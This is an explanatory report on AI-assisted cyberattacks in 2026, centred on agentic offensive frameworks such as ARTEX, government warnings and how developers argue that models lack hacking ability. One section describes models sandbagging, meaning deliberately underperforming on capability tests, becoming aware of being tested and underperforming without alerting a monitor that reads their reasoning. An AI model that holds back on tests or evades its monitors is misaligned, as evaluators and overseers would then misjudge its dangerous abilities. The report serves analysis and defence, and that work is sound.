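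Anthropic and Google also agree that attackers increasingly use agents to carry out attacks as well as to prepare them. This is weaker evidence of how common such attacks are, because both companies publish their most notable cases. Anthropic says its September cases are not typical. Google's May report found that attackers most often asked models for research and help with technical problems, much as other people do. The activity in Anthropic's 832 accounts looks more serious, but the researchers had selected accounts with detailed evidence of malicious activity.

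Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the American telecoms company, is only partly independent of Guru and colleagues' study of banned Claude users. Guru and colleagues gave Verizon an analysis of 11 months of data, then added a twelfth month for their own study. Verizon's findings that rely on this analysis share its strengths and weaknesses, including those that come from how Anthropic selected the accounts.

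Hultquist told reporters in September that it was safe to assume all attackers were using AI in some way and had benefited from it, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. If so, investigators have the same problem as researchers running trials, who struggle to keep AI out of the comparison group.

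## The attacks of autumn 2026 and the harm recorded so far

Since September 2026, organisations in several countries have reported a growing number of attacks using agentic offensive frameworks. These are freely available programs that connect a model to hacking tools and let it run attacks largely by itself. British and American agencies found nothing new in the methods but issued urgent warnings in November because the attacks were so fast and cheap. The extent of the harm is much less clear.

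### From security testing to attacks

The frameworks began as tools for automating penetration testing, the authorised attacks that organisations use to check their own defences. The best known, ARTEX, appeared in July 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Others include Cairn and PentAGI.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026) reports Microsoft's description of how ARTEX works. A user names the target, and a model divides the job into objectives that can be checked. Other agents then plan the work, carry it out and report back. The main difference between a penetration test and a crime is that the target's owner has agreed to the test, and the software cannot reliably check whether the owner has agreed.

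According to the FBI, attackers were using ARTEX by August, the month after its release. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. The news site The Record identified him as the Chinese security engineer Li Puhua. He took the code off GitHub on 8 October, but other people had already copied it. The security company Infrawatch saw the number of ARTEX servers rise sharply in early November, and by late November it had found more than 130 variants.

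ARTEX's users range from beginners to governments. Microsoft named four groups linked to China and two linked to North Korea that had adopted it. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, reported that criminals with few resources had used it for complex attacks.

### Why AI developers see so little of this

ARTEX has no model of its own, so each user has to connect one. The FBI examined copies that attackers controlled and found that most used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), the bureau said attackers use these models because they are cheap and reasonably capable, and have no apparent safeguards against requests presented as penetration testing.

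DeepSeek can see attackers who use its paid online service, but not those who run its open-weight models on their own machines. OpenAI and Anthropic can see neither group. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers ran it through Claude. Open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones, but an attacker looking for weak passwords may not need anything better.

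Attackers can also reach commercial models without opening an account themselves. The NCSC found that some were buying access to AI services from illegal resellers. The developer may then see only the reseller's account, with many customers' requests mixed together, and banning that account may do little more than move those customers to another reseller.

Amazon recorded a related method on decoy systems it runs to attract attackers. Between 3 October and 5 November, agents searched for other customers' API keys for AI services. The attackers ran the agents' models on stolen keys, so the victims paid for the search for more keys. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) notes that Amazon had only moderate confidence that ARTEX was involved and could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere. That caution is sensible because, during the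 2025 campaign, Claude reported passwords that did not work.

### What the agencies reported

In its 13 November warning, the FBI listed targets in finance, government, energy, healthcare and several other sectors, and said that some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, such as an administrator's, in under three hours. In attacks on South Korean financial institutions, they stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people.

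Some of the other numbers are easy to misread. The FBI linked ARTEX to a compromise of ConnectWise Cloud Backup that gave access to more than 2,250 customer organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But IBTimes UK explains that the figure counts organisations where the attackers tried to sign in, not confirmed breaches. Accounts of Vapor Panda, a Chinese group tracked by the security company CrowdStrike, also differ. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) says that the group's agents supported attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days, while The Vanguard USA says that they breached about 140 targets. The larger number may include failed attempts. The number of targets is a poor guide to the number of victims when an agent can try hundreds of targets with little effort.

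The NCSC published its guidance on 24 November. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC found that attackers were mostly using default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems, and weaknesses in the interfaces that programs use to exchange data. These were simpler openings than the known but unrepaired software flaws that Google's John Hultquist had emphasised that month. The difference matters to defenders because security updates do not usually fix leaked passwords or careless settings. Such weaknesses can go unnoticed for years, but the frameworks can find them within minutes, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports rise in AI-driven attacks*.

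On 30 November the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving the frameworks. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA agreed that the frameworks had not changed attackers' methods or the weaknesses they looked for, but said attackers could now target more organisations and try more ways into each. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that the agency did not give the number of incidents or name the federal agencies affected.

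### Why ordinary attacks can still be serious

Careful attention from a skilled attacker used to be scarce. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that such attackers therefore concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scans. An agent can examine a small company's forgotten web pages and old software as carefully as a person would examine a bank's.

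A simple calculation shows why this matters. An attacker who cares only about money will find a target worth trying when:

chance of success × gain from success > cost of trying

Suppose breaking into a small company would bring in £10,000, and a skilled person has a 5% chance of managing it in a day. The expected gain is £500, so the company is not worth attacking if that person could earn £800 from a day's work elsewhere. Now suppose an AI agent has only a 1% chance but costs £20 to run. The expected gain falls to £100, but that is five times the cost, so the company becomes a target.

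In this invented example, the agent makes attacks profitable against the many companies that were previously too small to be worth attacking. It does so even though it is much worse at hacking than the person and knows no techniques that the person lacks. Someone testing its abilities could fairly describe its help as limited.

The speed of attacks also causes trouble for organisations that notice them. Roth observes that an alert may arrive in seconds, while the decision to take an important system offline can take an hour. The security company Elastic found that attackers used stolen login details an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. The CSA, which held a private briefing with more than 800 heads of security, concluded that defenders' hardest problems were organisational. Teams set up to handle one incident faced attacks on several sites at once, and someone still had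 to approve each response.

Defenders could automate more of their decisions, but they have more to lose from a mistake than attackers do. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the NCSC's Dave Chismon explains that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers do without risking damage to the systems they protect. For example, an agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's booking system causes some of the harm an attack would. The NCSC therefore suggests automating low-risk tasks first, such as advising a human analyst.

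The frameworks are noisy, which helps defenders detect them. They send many requests in quick bursts and tend to touch decoy files and accounts that no legitimate user would open, so the NCSC recommends planting such decoys. The noisiness fits Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra had barely improved at evading detection. The CSA warns that decoys will have to change as the frameworks do, and the noise helps only defenders who monitor their systems. Most of the agencies' other advice would have been familiar ten years ago: taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, using strong login checks, and giving each account only the access it requires.

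### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The most prominent British case came two days after the NCSC's guidance. On the night of Thursday 26 November, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, detected an intrusion attempt. It announced disruption to some online services on Friday and confirmed the next day that a deliberate attack had caused it. The DWP had taken a range of services offline as a precaution, and several were still offline on Saturday, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack*.

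Payments continued as normal. Some people could not attend appointments or update their details, and the department said it would not penalise them. The department had shut services down itself, so the disruption reflects its response to the attack more than what the attackers could do.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. He ordered an urgent investigation, asked the department to commission an expert review, and requested a rapid assessment of cyber defences across government. Burnham used the attack to support his argument that humans must keep control of AI, so he had a political reason to mention AI. He may also have had early information from investigators. IBTimes UK cautions against treating his statement as a completed forensic finding.

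The government has not identified the attackers, the AI tools or the methods. No public evidence connects ARTEX or Cairn to the attack, although the timing makes an agentic offensive framework a natural suspicion. The department described the attack as "an attempt to gain unauthorized access", which does not establish how far the attackers got. It said that there was no evidence of data loss, but investigators were still checking whether anyone had viewed or copied information. The investigation was only days old, so the lack of evidence of data loss is only weak evidence that the data were safe.

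### Counting the harm

The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber-attacks in its latest reporting year, gave support in 337 cases and classed 80 of those as nationally significant. The table compares these figures with earlier ones from Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* (2026), TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025) and TRT World's *UK facing increased hostile activity in cyberspace, security official warns* (2024). The 2024 figure for nationally significant incidents follows from TechRepublic's statement that the number more than doubled the next year.

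| Annual review | Incidents handled | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 371 | – |
| 2024 | 430 | Fewer than 102 |
| 2025 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 337 | 80 |

Nationally significant incidents fell by 61% in a year when models became far better at hacking. The fall followed an unusually bad year, and a change in how the agency classifies incidents could also have contributed, so it doesn't establish that AI did no harm or that it helped defenders more than attackers. But the figures show no surge in serious attacks up to the end of August, when the reporting year closed. The attacks of autumn 2026 will appear in the next review.

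Even then, the number of nationally significant incidents may be a poor measure of the harm. If cheap agents mainly cause more break-ins at small companies, few of those break-ins will be serious enough to be included.

The government's survey of businesses covers smaller victims. In the 2025–26 survey, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year, about the same as the year before and down from 50% in 2023–24. The share hit by ransomware fell from 3% to 1%, but the share that lost revenue or market value because of an attack or breach rose from 2% to 5%, according to Computer Weekly's *Almost half of UK businesses hit by cyber attacks* (2026). This survey also came before the autumn. The 43% figure counts a business once however many attacks it suffers, so it could stay the same even if attackers became much more persistent.

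Working out how much of the harm is due to AI is even harder. A victim's records show the requests that reached its systems, but often not what produced them. Rapid login attempts could come from an AI agent or from the kind of simple script attackers have used for decades. If an attacker used a model only to prepare the attack, the victim may find no trace of the model.

Finding that an attacker used AI also does not show that the attack would have failed without it. Suppose attackers use an AI framework to break into 100 organisations through default passwords, and an ordinary scanner would have got them into 70. AI was involved in all 100 break-ins but caused only 30. If attackers replace scanners with these frameworks, the number of AI-assisted attacks will rise even if the total number of attacks does not.

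Publicity also makes the attacks harder to count. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and organisations in several sectors have reported incidents. But in November the FBI and the NCSC told organisations what such attacks look like, so some victims may now recognise attacks they would have missed in the summer.

Infrawatch's observations suggest the increase was real, because they do not depend on victims' reports and the rise in ARTEX servers began before the FBI's warning. The company has also tracked 10,848 services on 8,105 machines running agentic offensive frameworks. Some of these machines may belong to legitimate testers and researchers, and the total probably excludes frameworks on private networks.

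A bill the British government plans to pass would require providers of essential services to report serious incidents within 24 hours. This should make the totals more complete, but it will not show how much AI contributed unless investigators also record how the attackers worked and whether simpler tools would have been enough.

### How the official forecasts compare with the record

In January 2024, the NCSC forecast that AI would give novices no help in moving through a network over the next two years. By November 2026, the CSA was reporting that frameworks moved rapidly between machines inside networks and had let criminals with few resources carry out complex attacks. The forecast period had ended ten months earlier, so this does not prove the NCSC wrong, but it shows how soon its forecast went out of date.

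The agency's second forecast, from May 2025, looked ahead to 2027 and can be compared more directly.

| What the NCSC expected | The record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| More frequent and intense attacks, mostly through existing methods | Fits the autumn attacks well |
| Criminals repurposing open-source models and commercial penetration-testing tools | Largely fits, although ARTEX was free |
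| The most important development in finding and exploiting software flaws | Fits tests of the strongest models, but not most of the autumn attacks |
| Fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely, with skilled people still needed | Increasingly doubtful |

Whether the last forecast has failed depends on what counts as an "advanced" attack. The frameworks automate a great deal, but most of their known attacks are simple. The 2025 espionage campaign was more sophisticated, but people approved its main steps. GPT-6.2 Astra carried out an advanced attack without human help, but only on a test network. Google's November report of a system that analysed and exploited flaws without human involvement comes closest to a counterexample. A single such attack would not show that the NCSC's estimate was unreasonable, because the NCSC uses "unlikely" to mean a probability of roughly 25–35%. Its statement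 that "skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop" seems less accurate than the forecast, because the FBI now says that people with minimal expertise can run complex operations.

The NCSC was right that most attacks would use existing methods. *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), a summary of the NCSC's latest annual review by the technology trade association techUK, reports that none of the AI use the agency had observed in real attacks made a new class of attack possible.

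In its newest forecast, published on 3 November 2026, the agency says AI-powered malware is "highly likely" to feature in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, also warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. Software companies were fixing far more flaws than before, and the maintainers of Linux alone had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

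Three weeks later the NCSC described a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements are compatible, because the attacks it described relied mainly on poor passwords and settings rather than the newly discovered flaws. Attackers may still learn to exploit those flaws on a large scale, which would add to the harm they are already causing with cheap models and old security mistakes.

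## How to argue that a model cannot do something, and where the argument fails

In most findings of limited capability in 2024 and 2025, a model did badly on some hacking tasks and its developer concluded that it could not help attackers much, usually without explaining how the conclusion followed. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out the missing reasoning. It adapts the safety case, a structured argument that engineers use to show that something like a nuclear plant is acceptably safe. The template is for an "inability" argument, an argument that the model is too weak to do serious harm even without safeguards. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* points out that people make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system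 is safe.

### The argument in five premises

In simplified form, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the model could add unacceptable risk at all, it could do so through the attack scenarios that the testers chose.
2. To do so, it would need certain abilities.
3. A model with those abilities would reach a set score on the test tasks if the testers drew out its full ability.
4. The testers did draw out its full ability.
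5. The model scored below that level.

If all five premises are true, the model does not add unacceptable risk. Anyone who doubts the conclusion must therefore doubt at least one premise, which makes disagreements easier to locate. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", the ways each step might fail.

Their template treats each claim as either true or false, and they suggest that later versions use probabilities. Suppose each premise has a 90% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true is then 59% (0.9⁵). The other 41% is the chance that the argument is unsound, not the chance that the model is dangerous, since a model can be harmless even if the tests were bad.

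### One scenario worked through

A scenario in the template combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person with a technical job but little security knowledge tries to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as a water supplier's systems. The developer has to show that the model cannot make this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next level up.

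Two sets of CTFs stand in for the real work, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. To set the pass marks, testers need to know how non-experts and apprentices do with only an internet search. They can then test non-experts who use the model, and also the model as an agent. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Who attempted the tasks | Finding flaws | Exploiting flaws |
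|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with internet search | 10% | 5% |
| Non-experts with the model | 18% | 9% |
| The model as an agent | 22% | 12% |
| Apprentices with internet search | 40% | 30% |

The model stays below the apprentices on both sets, so the developer could conclude that it passes. It has to stay below them on both because a model that can only exploit flaws would still help an attacker who looks up published ones.

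Yet the model has almost doubled the non-experts' success rates. Goemans and colleagues write that such a model "cannot uplift" the attacker, by which they mean it cannot raise the attacker to a higher level of skill. The phrase would mislead a reader who took it to mean no uplift at all.

AISI adds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold. If the agent had found 38% of the flaws, it would still have been below the threshold, but a slightly better scaffold or a small error in setting the threshold could have reversed the result.

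### Google's search for the costly steps

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind started from the attacker's costs instead of levels of skill. They argued that the main danger was a "cost collapse" in the stages of an attack that had always been slow, expensive or difficult. If *c* is the cost of a stage and *s* is the share of it that a model saves, the attack now costs:

new cost = sum over all stages of *c* × (1 − *s*)

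Suppose an attack takes 100 working days, of which 10 are for reconnaissance, 70 for finding and exploiting a flaw, and 20 for everything else. A model that does all the reconnaissance saves 10 days, while one that halves the work on the flaw saves 35.

The researchers chose seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. They used records of real break-ins and experts' cost estimates to find the bottlenecks, then picked 50 unpublished challenges that tested the skills involved. They compared the method to how economists measure inflation by repeatedly pricing the same basket of goods.

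In early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It succeeded in 40% of tests of staying hidden but only about 6% of tests of exploiting flaws, and the researchers judged that it could not give attackers breakthrough abilities. It often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations of a failed approach, and the researchers allowed it only 30 commands per challenge, which left little room to recover from mistakes. They had also proposed a score for the total cost that a model saves attackers, but they published success rates and a chart of potential savings instead. Inferring cheaper attacks from solved challenges therefore still required judgement.

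Google has since built the method into its safety rules. The rules define a critical capability level, at which a model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm, and a lower alert threshold that gives early warning. The table shows how Google's verdicts changed. The figures for 2025 come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and the earlier paper. The verdict on Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' published documents. The verdict on Gemini 4 Argon comes from Google's safety report, as quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

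| Model | Date | Hard challenges solved | Google's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Early 2025 | 1 of 12 | No breakthrough abilities |
| Gemini 2.5 models | 2025 | 6 of 12 | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 11 of 12 | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | – | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached |
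| Gemini 4 Argon | Autumn 2026 | – | Cannot rule out that it is approaching the critical level without safeguards |

Some of the improvement may come from more generous testing, since by November 2025 Google was making 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded.

Google judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below the critical level mainly because it failed all 13 challenges in a new set that simulated whole attacks. If the 13 were a random sample of such attacks, the result would still be consistent with a model that could complete up to about 25% of them. Google had introduced this harder set just as the model was mastering the old one. It had a good reason, because the old challenges tested only single steps. But Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure can lead testers to choose tasks that the model does badly on, and outsiders cannot easily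 tell the two motives apart. Developers could reduce the suspicion by publishing their tasks' difficulty and pass marks beforehand. Zhang proposes publishing assumptions about the attacker in advance too, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial.

By autumn 2026, Google was relying more on safeguards and restricted access than on the argument that its models couldn't carry out attacks. It first released Argon only to trusted defenders, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*. A month later, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54.8% on ExploitGym without guardrails (Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026)). In May, Mythos Preview had exploited 17% of the flaws in the same test, although the conditions may have differed.

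### Attacks that the scenarios leave out

Developers can't test a model on a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues therefore ask them to watch for new attacks after release, revise the argument if any appear, and be able to take the model offline quickly. This makes part of the inability argument a promise about what the developer will do in the future. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could come too fast for this to work, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

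The scenarios can also miss familiar attacks. The template grades attackers by skill, so a model would pass if it let attackers hit a hundred times as many targets without changing their skill. The frameworks used in the autumn 2026 attacks had much the same effect. Goemans and colleagues had recognised this gap and called for further work on it. A method based on costs handles it better in principle, but Google's cost model for Gemini 3 Pro drew on just over ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years. A large number of small thefts would not resemble any of them.

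A model that cannot help with the easiest attacks may still help with harder ones, because what people find hard poorly predicts what models find hard, as GPT-6 Astra's results in Irregular's tests showed. Testers save effort by assuming otherwise, but they should include some difficult scenarios even when a model fails the simple ones.

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues also left out attacks by models acting on their own, which they considered speculative. Within two years, agents had broken into real organisations during safety tests.

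### How tests make a model look weaker or stronger than it is

If a test underestimates a model's abilities, a finding that the model cannot do something may be false, whereas overestimating them usually leads to a false alarm.

| Cause | Measured ability | How testers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Weak scaffold | Too low | Try several scaffolds, including free ones |
| Small budget | Too low | Raise the budget until results stop improving |
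| Refusals | Too low | Test a version without safeguards |
| Model holds back | Too low | Compare with harmless tasks, or train it on solutions |
| Leaked answers | Too high | Use new or unpublished tasks |
| Cheating | Too high | Read the records of each run |
| Hints and planted flaws | Too high | Use real software and give no hints |
| No defenders | Too high for guarded targets | Add people or software that respond |

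AISI's work on token budgets shows how large the errors in the first half of the table can be. Refusals are a simpler problem but can matter as much. If a model refuses 40% of tasks and solves half of the rest, it scores 30%, although it might have solved 50% without refusals.

Goemans and colleagues say testers should improve a model's prompts and tools and give it extra training until they know of nothing else that would predictably help much. They would accept less effort if the scenario involves an unskilled attacker, who presumably could not do all this. That exception no longer looks safe, because experts can build a good scaffold and give it away, as the developer of ARTEX did. At the other extreme, a government may train a model on a private collection of flaws that the testers do not have. In their template, Goemans and colleagues propose setting the threshold low enough to leave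 room for such improvements.

Testers often overestimate a model's ability because of how they build their tasks. The security researcher David Brumley described several examples in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026). Some tests give the model a crash report that names the faulty part of the program, which removes most of the search. Others accept any crash as a success, so the model can score by finding the same easy flaw repeatedly. Brumley also reports that half of the hand-made challenges in a hacking contest run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, contained flaws that the organisers had not noticed. A model may solve such a challenge by an easier route than the organisers intended.

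A result can still be useful when the model took shortcuts. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, two of them with unintended shortcuts. Google's experts read the records, decided that the model could probably have solved both properly, and counted them. This was the cautious choice, because leaving them out would have lowered the score to 9.

The errors do not reliably cancel out. A test may overstate how well a model exploits flaws, because someone planted them, and understate how long it can keep an attack going, because the budget ran out. The overall score could then be about right even though the test measured both skills incorrectly.

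### Models that hold back

A model sandbags when it deliberately does badly on a test. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the leading models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, and considered it less relevant to misuse than to models that act against their developers' wishes. But a model that hides an ability from testers may still use it for a customer, so sandbagging can undermine a finding about misuse too.

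A model has to recognise tests to hold back only on them. Thezvi's review of Argon's safety report found that Argon was much more aware of being in a test than earlier Google models, with mixed evidence on whether this changed its behaviour. Google also could not rule out that Argon was approaching a level of stealth and situational awareness that might help a model evade human oversight. Recognising tests removes one reason to think a model cannot sandbag, but it does not prove that the model does. According to a blog post by pytholic, recent experiments found that even fairly small models could underperform without alerting a monitor that read their reasoning, although they were less successful at underperforming when they tried harder to hide it.

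Testers can look for sandbagging by comparing a model's scores on dangerous skills with its scores on related harmless ones, as *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* suggests for tests on weapons. Suppose that earlier models' scores for exploiting flaws were always within 5 percentage points of what their scores for ordinary debugging predicted. If a new model's debugging score predicts 60% and it scores 25%, the testers should find out why. The model might be sandbagging, but it might also be refusing or have a real weakness. This check would miss a model that also held back on debugging.

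Testers can also train the model on correct solutions. If the model already has the skill, it should then improve quickly, and the skill would be hard to keep hidden. But the training may fail if the examples are poor or do not show the way the model would have solved the tasks.

### Why the finding needs a date

When a test shows that a model cannot do something, the result applies to the model with the tools and budget it had, and either can change while the model stays the same. Incalmo, for example, let models take over networks that they had failed to take over with only ordinary tools. Results with agents later overturned RAND's results with chatbots, although the agents also used newer models.

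By a rough calculation, a larger token budget alone can lengthen a model's measured time horizon as much as a year of progress in the models. AISI found that raising the token cap lengthened the strongest models' time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. That is a sevenfold increase, or 2.8 doublings, which would take about 13 months at one doubling every 4.7 months. A developer that had tested with the smaller cap and expected a year's safety margin might have had none.

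New models also make findings obsolete. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models available by the end of January 2026, which consistently failed the Cybench puzzles that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. By April, Mythos Preview could solve every Cybench puzzle that Anthropic gave it. Liu and colleagues had stated their cut-off date, so readers could see that the finding did not cover the new model.

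The targets also change. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, notes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that people keep discovering new flaws and repairing old ones, which makes lasting thresholds difficult to set. A model can become less dangerous than its test results suggest when a flaw is repaired, or more dangerous when a new one is published. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that other industries handle such changes by maintaining a safety case until the system goes out of use.

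### What a usable statement contains

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (August 2025) summarised outside tests as showing that the model's ability to carry out whole cyber-attacks remained "below the level of a human professional". This may well have been true, but the summary doesn't specify what kind of professional xAI meant, how much computing the testers used or how long the finding should hold. The comparison is also unhelpful, because a model that is worse than a professional can still greatly help a beginner.

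A more useful statement might read like this invented one:

> On 1 March, version 3.2 of the model solved 12 of 60 unpublished tasks with its safeguards off. We used the best of three scaffolds, with up to 50 million tokens and 20 attempts per task. Apprentices solved 27 of the tasks using internet search but no AI. Nobody defended the test systems. We will repeat the test by 1 June, or sooner if a new tool raises the score above 18.

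The version number matters because some updates, like the one to Mythos Preview, keep the old name. Because the report states that the safeguards were off, readers know that the result does not depend on refusals, and they can judge from the budget how hard the testers tried. They can compare the 12 successes with the apprentices' score, and the retest date limits how long they rely on the result. The trigger of 18 is well below the apprentices' 27, which leaves some room for error.

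*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, recommends that testers also identify the bottleneck that the model removes and how this changes an attack's speed, scale, reliability or secrecy. They should describe what people still have to do and whether the same ability helps defenders.

Even a statement this complete would not prove that a model cannot do something. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian MPs in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He is right as a matter of logic, because a single success proves a capability that no number of failures can rule out. Failures can still be good evidence if the model falls far short under generous conditions, but they are poor evidence near a threshold, where most of the difficult release decisions arise.

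A retest date helps only if the developer can act on the new result. The developer of an open-weight model cannot, so Goemans and colleagues want that developer to show before release that the model will remain too weak for as long as attackers use it, given the tools and budgets they are likely to have over that time.

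## The case for monitoring before harm is large, and the objections

A finding that models have limited capability can go out of date, so someone has to keep checking whether it still holds. OpenAI drew this conclusion in 2024, when it called its models' hacking abilities limited but still recommended staying ahead of threats. Early monitoring means watching what models can do and how people use them before anyone has recorded serious harm. Few people object to it in general, but some of the measures that companies justify as early monitoring are expensive, intrusive or unfair to honest users.

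### The argument and who makes it

Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Models' hacking ability rises quickly.
2. Defences take months or years to build.
3. Harm becomes visible only some time after a model has made it possible.
4. What the most skilled attackers do with models now, others will do later.
5. Nobody can recall a model once its files are public.

If these are true, a developer or government that waits for clear evidence of damage will start to prepare too late.

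The developers have stated some of the premises themselves. In 2024 OpenAI treated what sophisticated groups do as a guide to what might become widespread, and in December 2025 it wrote that cyber capabilities were advancing rapidly. In March 2025 Anthropic said it was investing in protections early so that they would be ready in time, though mainly with biological weapons in mind. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had published its Preparedness Framework "well before" models approached such abilities, so that it could plan what to do when they arrived.

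The argument for early monitoring is much weaker without the premises that harm appears late and that a release cannot be undone, neither of which was in OpenAI's 2024 announcement. If harm appeared at once, a developer could wait for the first serious incident and then respond. If the developer could also withdraw every copy of the model, a mistaken release would be short-lived.

The premise about late harm has good support. Two of the organisations that Claude models broke into during Anthropic's tests had not noticed the break-ins, and the NCSC's latest annual figures ended just before the attacks of autumn 2026. The premise about irreversible release is certain for open-weight models, but it applies to closed models only if someone steals their files.

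There is mixed evidence that skilled attackers show what others will do next. Within a year of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, ordinary criminals could download ARTEX, which works in a similar way. But ARTEX came from a security engineer, not a spy agency, so a developer that watched only the most skilled attackers could have missed it. New tools for security testers may be just as good a guide to what ordinary criminals will do next.

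### When preparation has to start

The first two premises can be turned into a date. If ability doubles at a steady rate, then:

months until the dangerous level = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level ÷ current ability)

latest safe start = months until the dangerous level − months needed to build safeguards

In an invented example, today's best model can reliably complete hacking tasks that take an expert one hour. The danger becomes serious once models can complete 16-hour tasks, which is four doublings away. Safeguards take 12 months to build.

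| Doubling time | Model reaches 16 hours | Latest safe start | Model's ability at that start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Month 32 | Month 20 | 5.7 hours |
| 4 months | Month 16 | Month 4 | 2 hours |
| 3 months | Month 12 | Now | 1 hour |
| 2 months | Month 8 | Four months ago | 15 minutes |

When the doubling time falls from eight months to four, the dangerous level is reached in half the time. Because the safeguards still take a year to build, the time left before work on them must start falls by 80%, from 20 months to 4.

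The last column shows why a developer can call a model's abilities limited and still prepare for dangerous ones without contradicting itself. With a four-month doubling time, work has to start when the model can do tasks only one eighth as long as those that matter. At that point, testers would be right to report that the model was far from dangerous.

Someone who is unsure whether the doubling time is four months or eight might plan for six. They would then have to start by month 12 and would finish the safeguards in month 24. If the doubling time was actually four months, the model would have been dangerous for eight months by then. Starting in month 4 avoids that risk, but if the doubling time was eight months, the safeguards would be ready 16 months early. Which mistake is worse depends on how much the safeguards cost before they are needed and how much damage a dangerous model could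 do in eight months.

Progress is also less steady than the formula assumes. Suppose the next model is four times as capable as today's, a jump of two doublings. With a four-month doubling time, the dangerous level is now eight months away instead of 16, and the work should have started four months ago. AISI saw a jump above its trend in April 2026, so a start date based on a trend needs a margin for surprises. It also needs one for the time between tests, because a developer that tests every six months may learn of a change almost six months late.

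The dangerous level is the hardest number to choose. Nobody knows what length of task a model must be able to complete before attacks on real organisations become much more damaging, and the autumn attacks suggest that cheap agents far less capable than the best models can cause trouble. If the level in the example were four hours instead of 16, with a four-month doubling time, the latest start would have been four months ago.

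### How far the forecasters were out

Forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analysed predictions from 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, yet the group underestimated progress on Cybench, the collection of hacking puzzles. The best score was 35% when they made their predictions. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the result was 82%.

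This was their largest error on the five tests in the survey. They were almost exactly right about two of the others, one on mathematics and one on AI research. Some who explained their Cybench forecasts had just thought the puzzles were hard and had not extended the recent trend. Many expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

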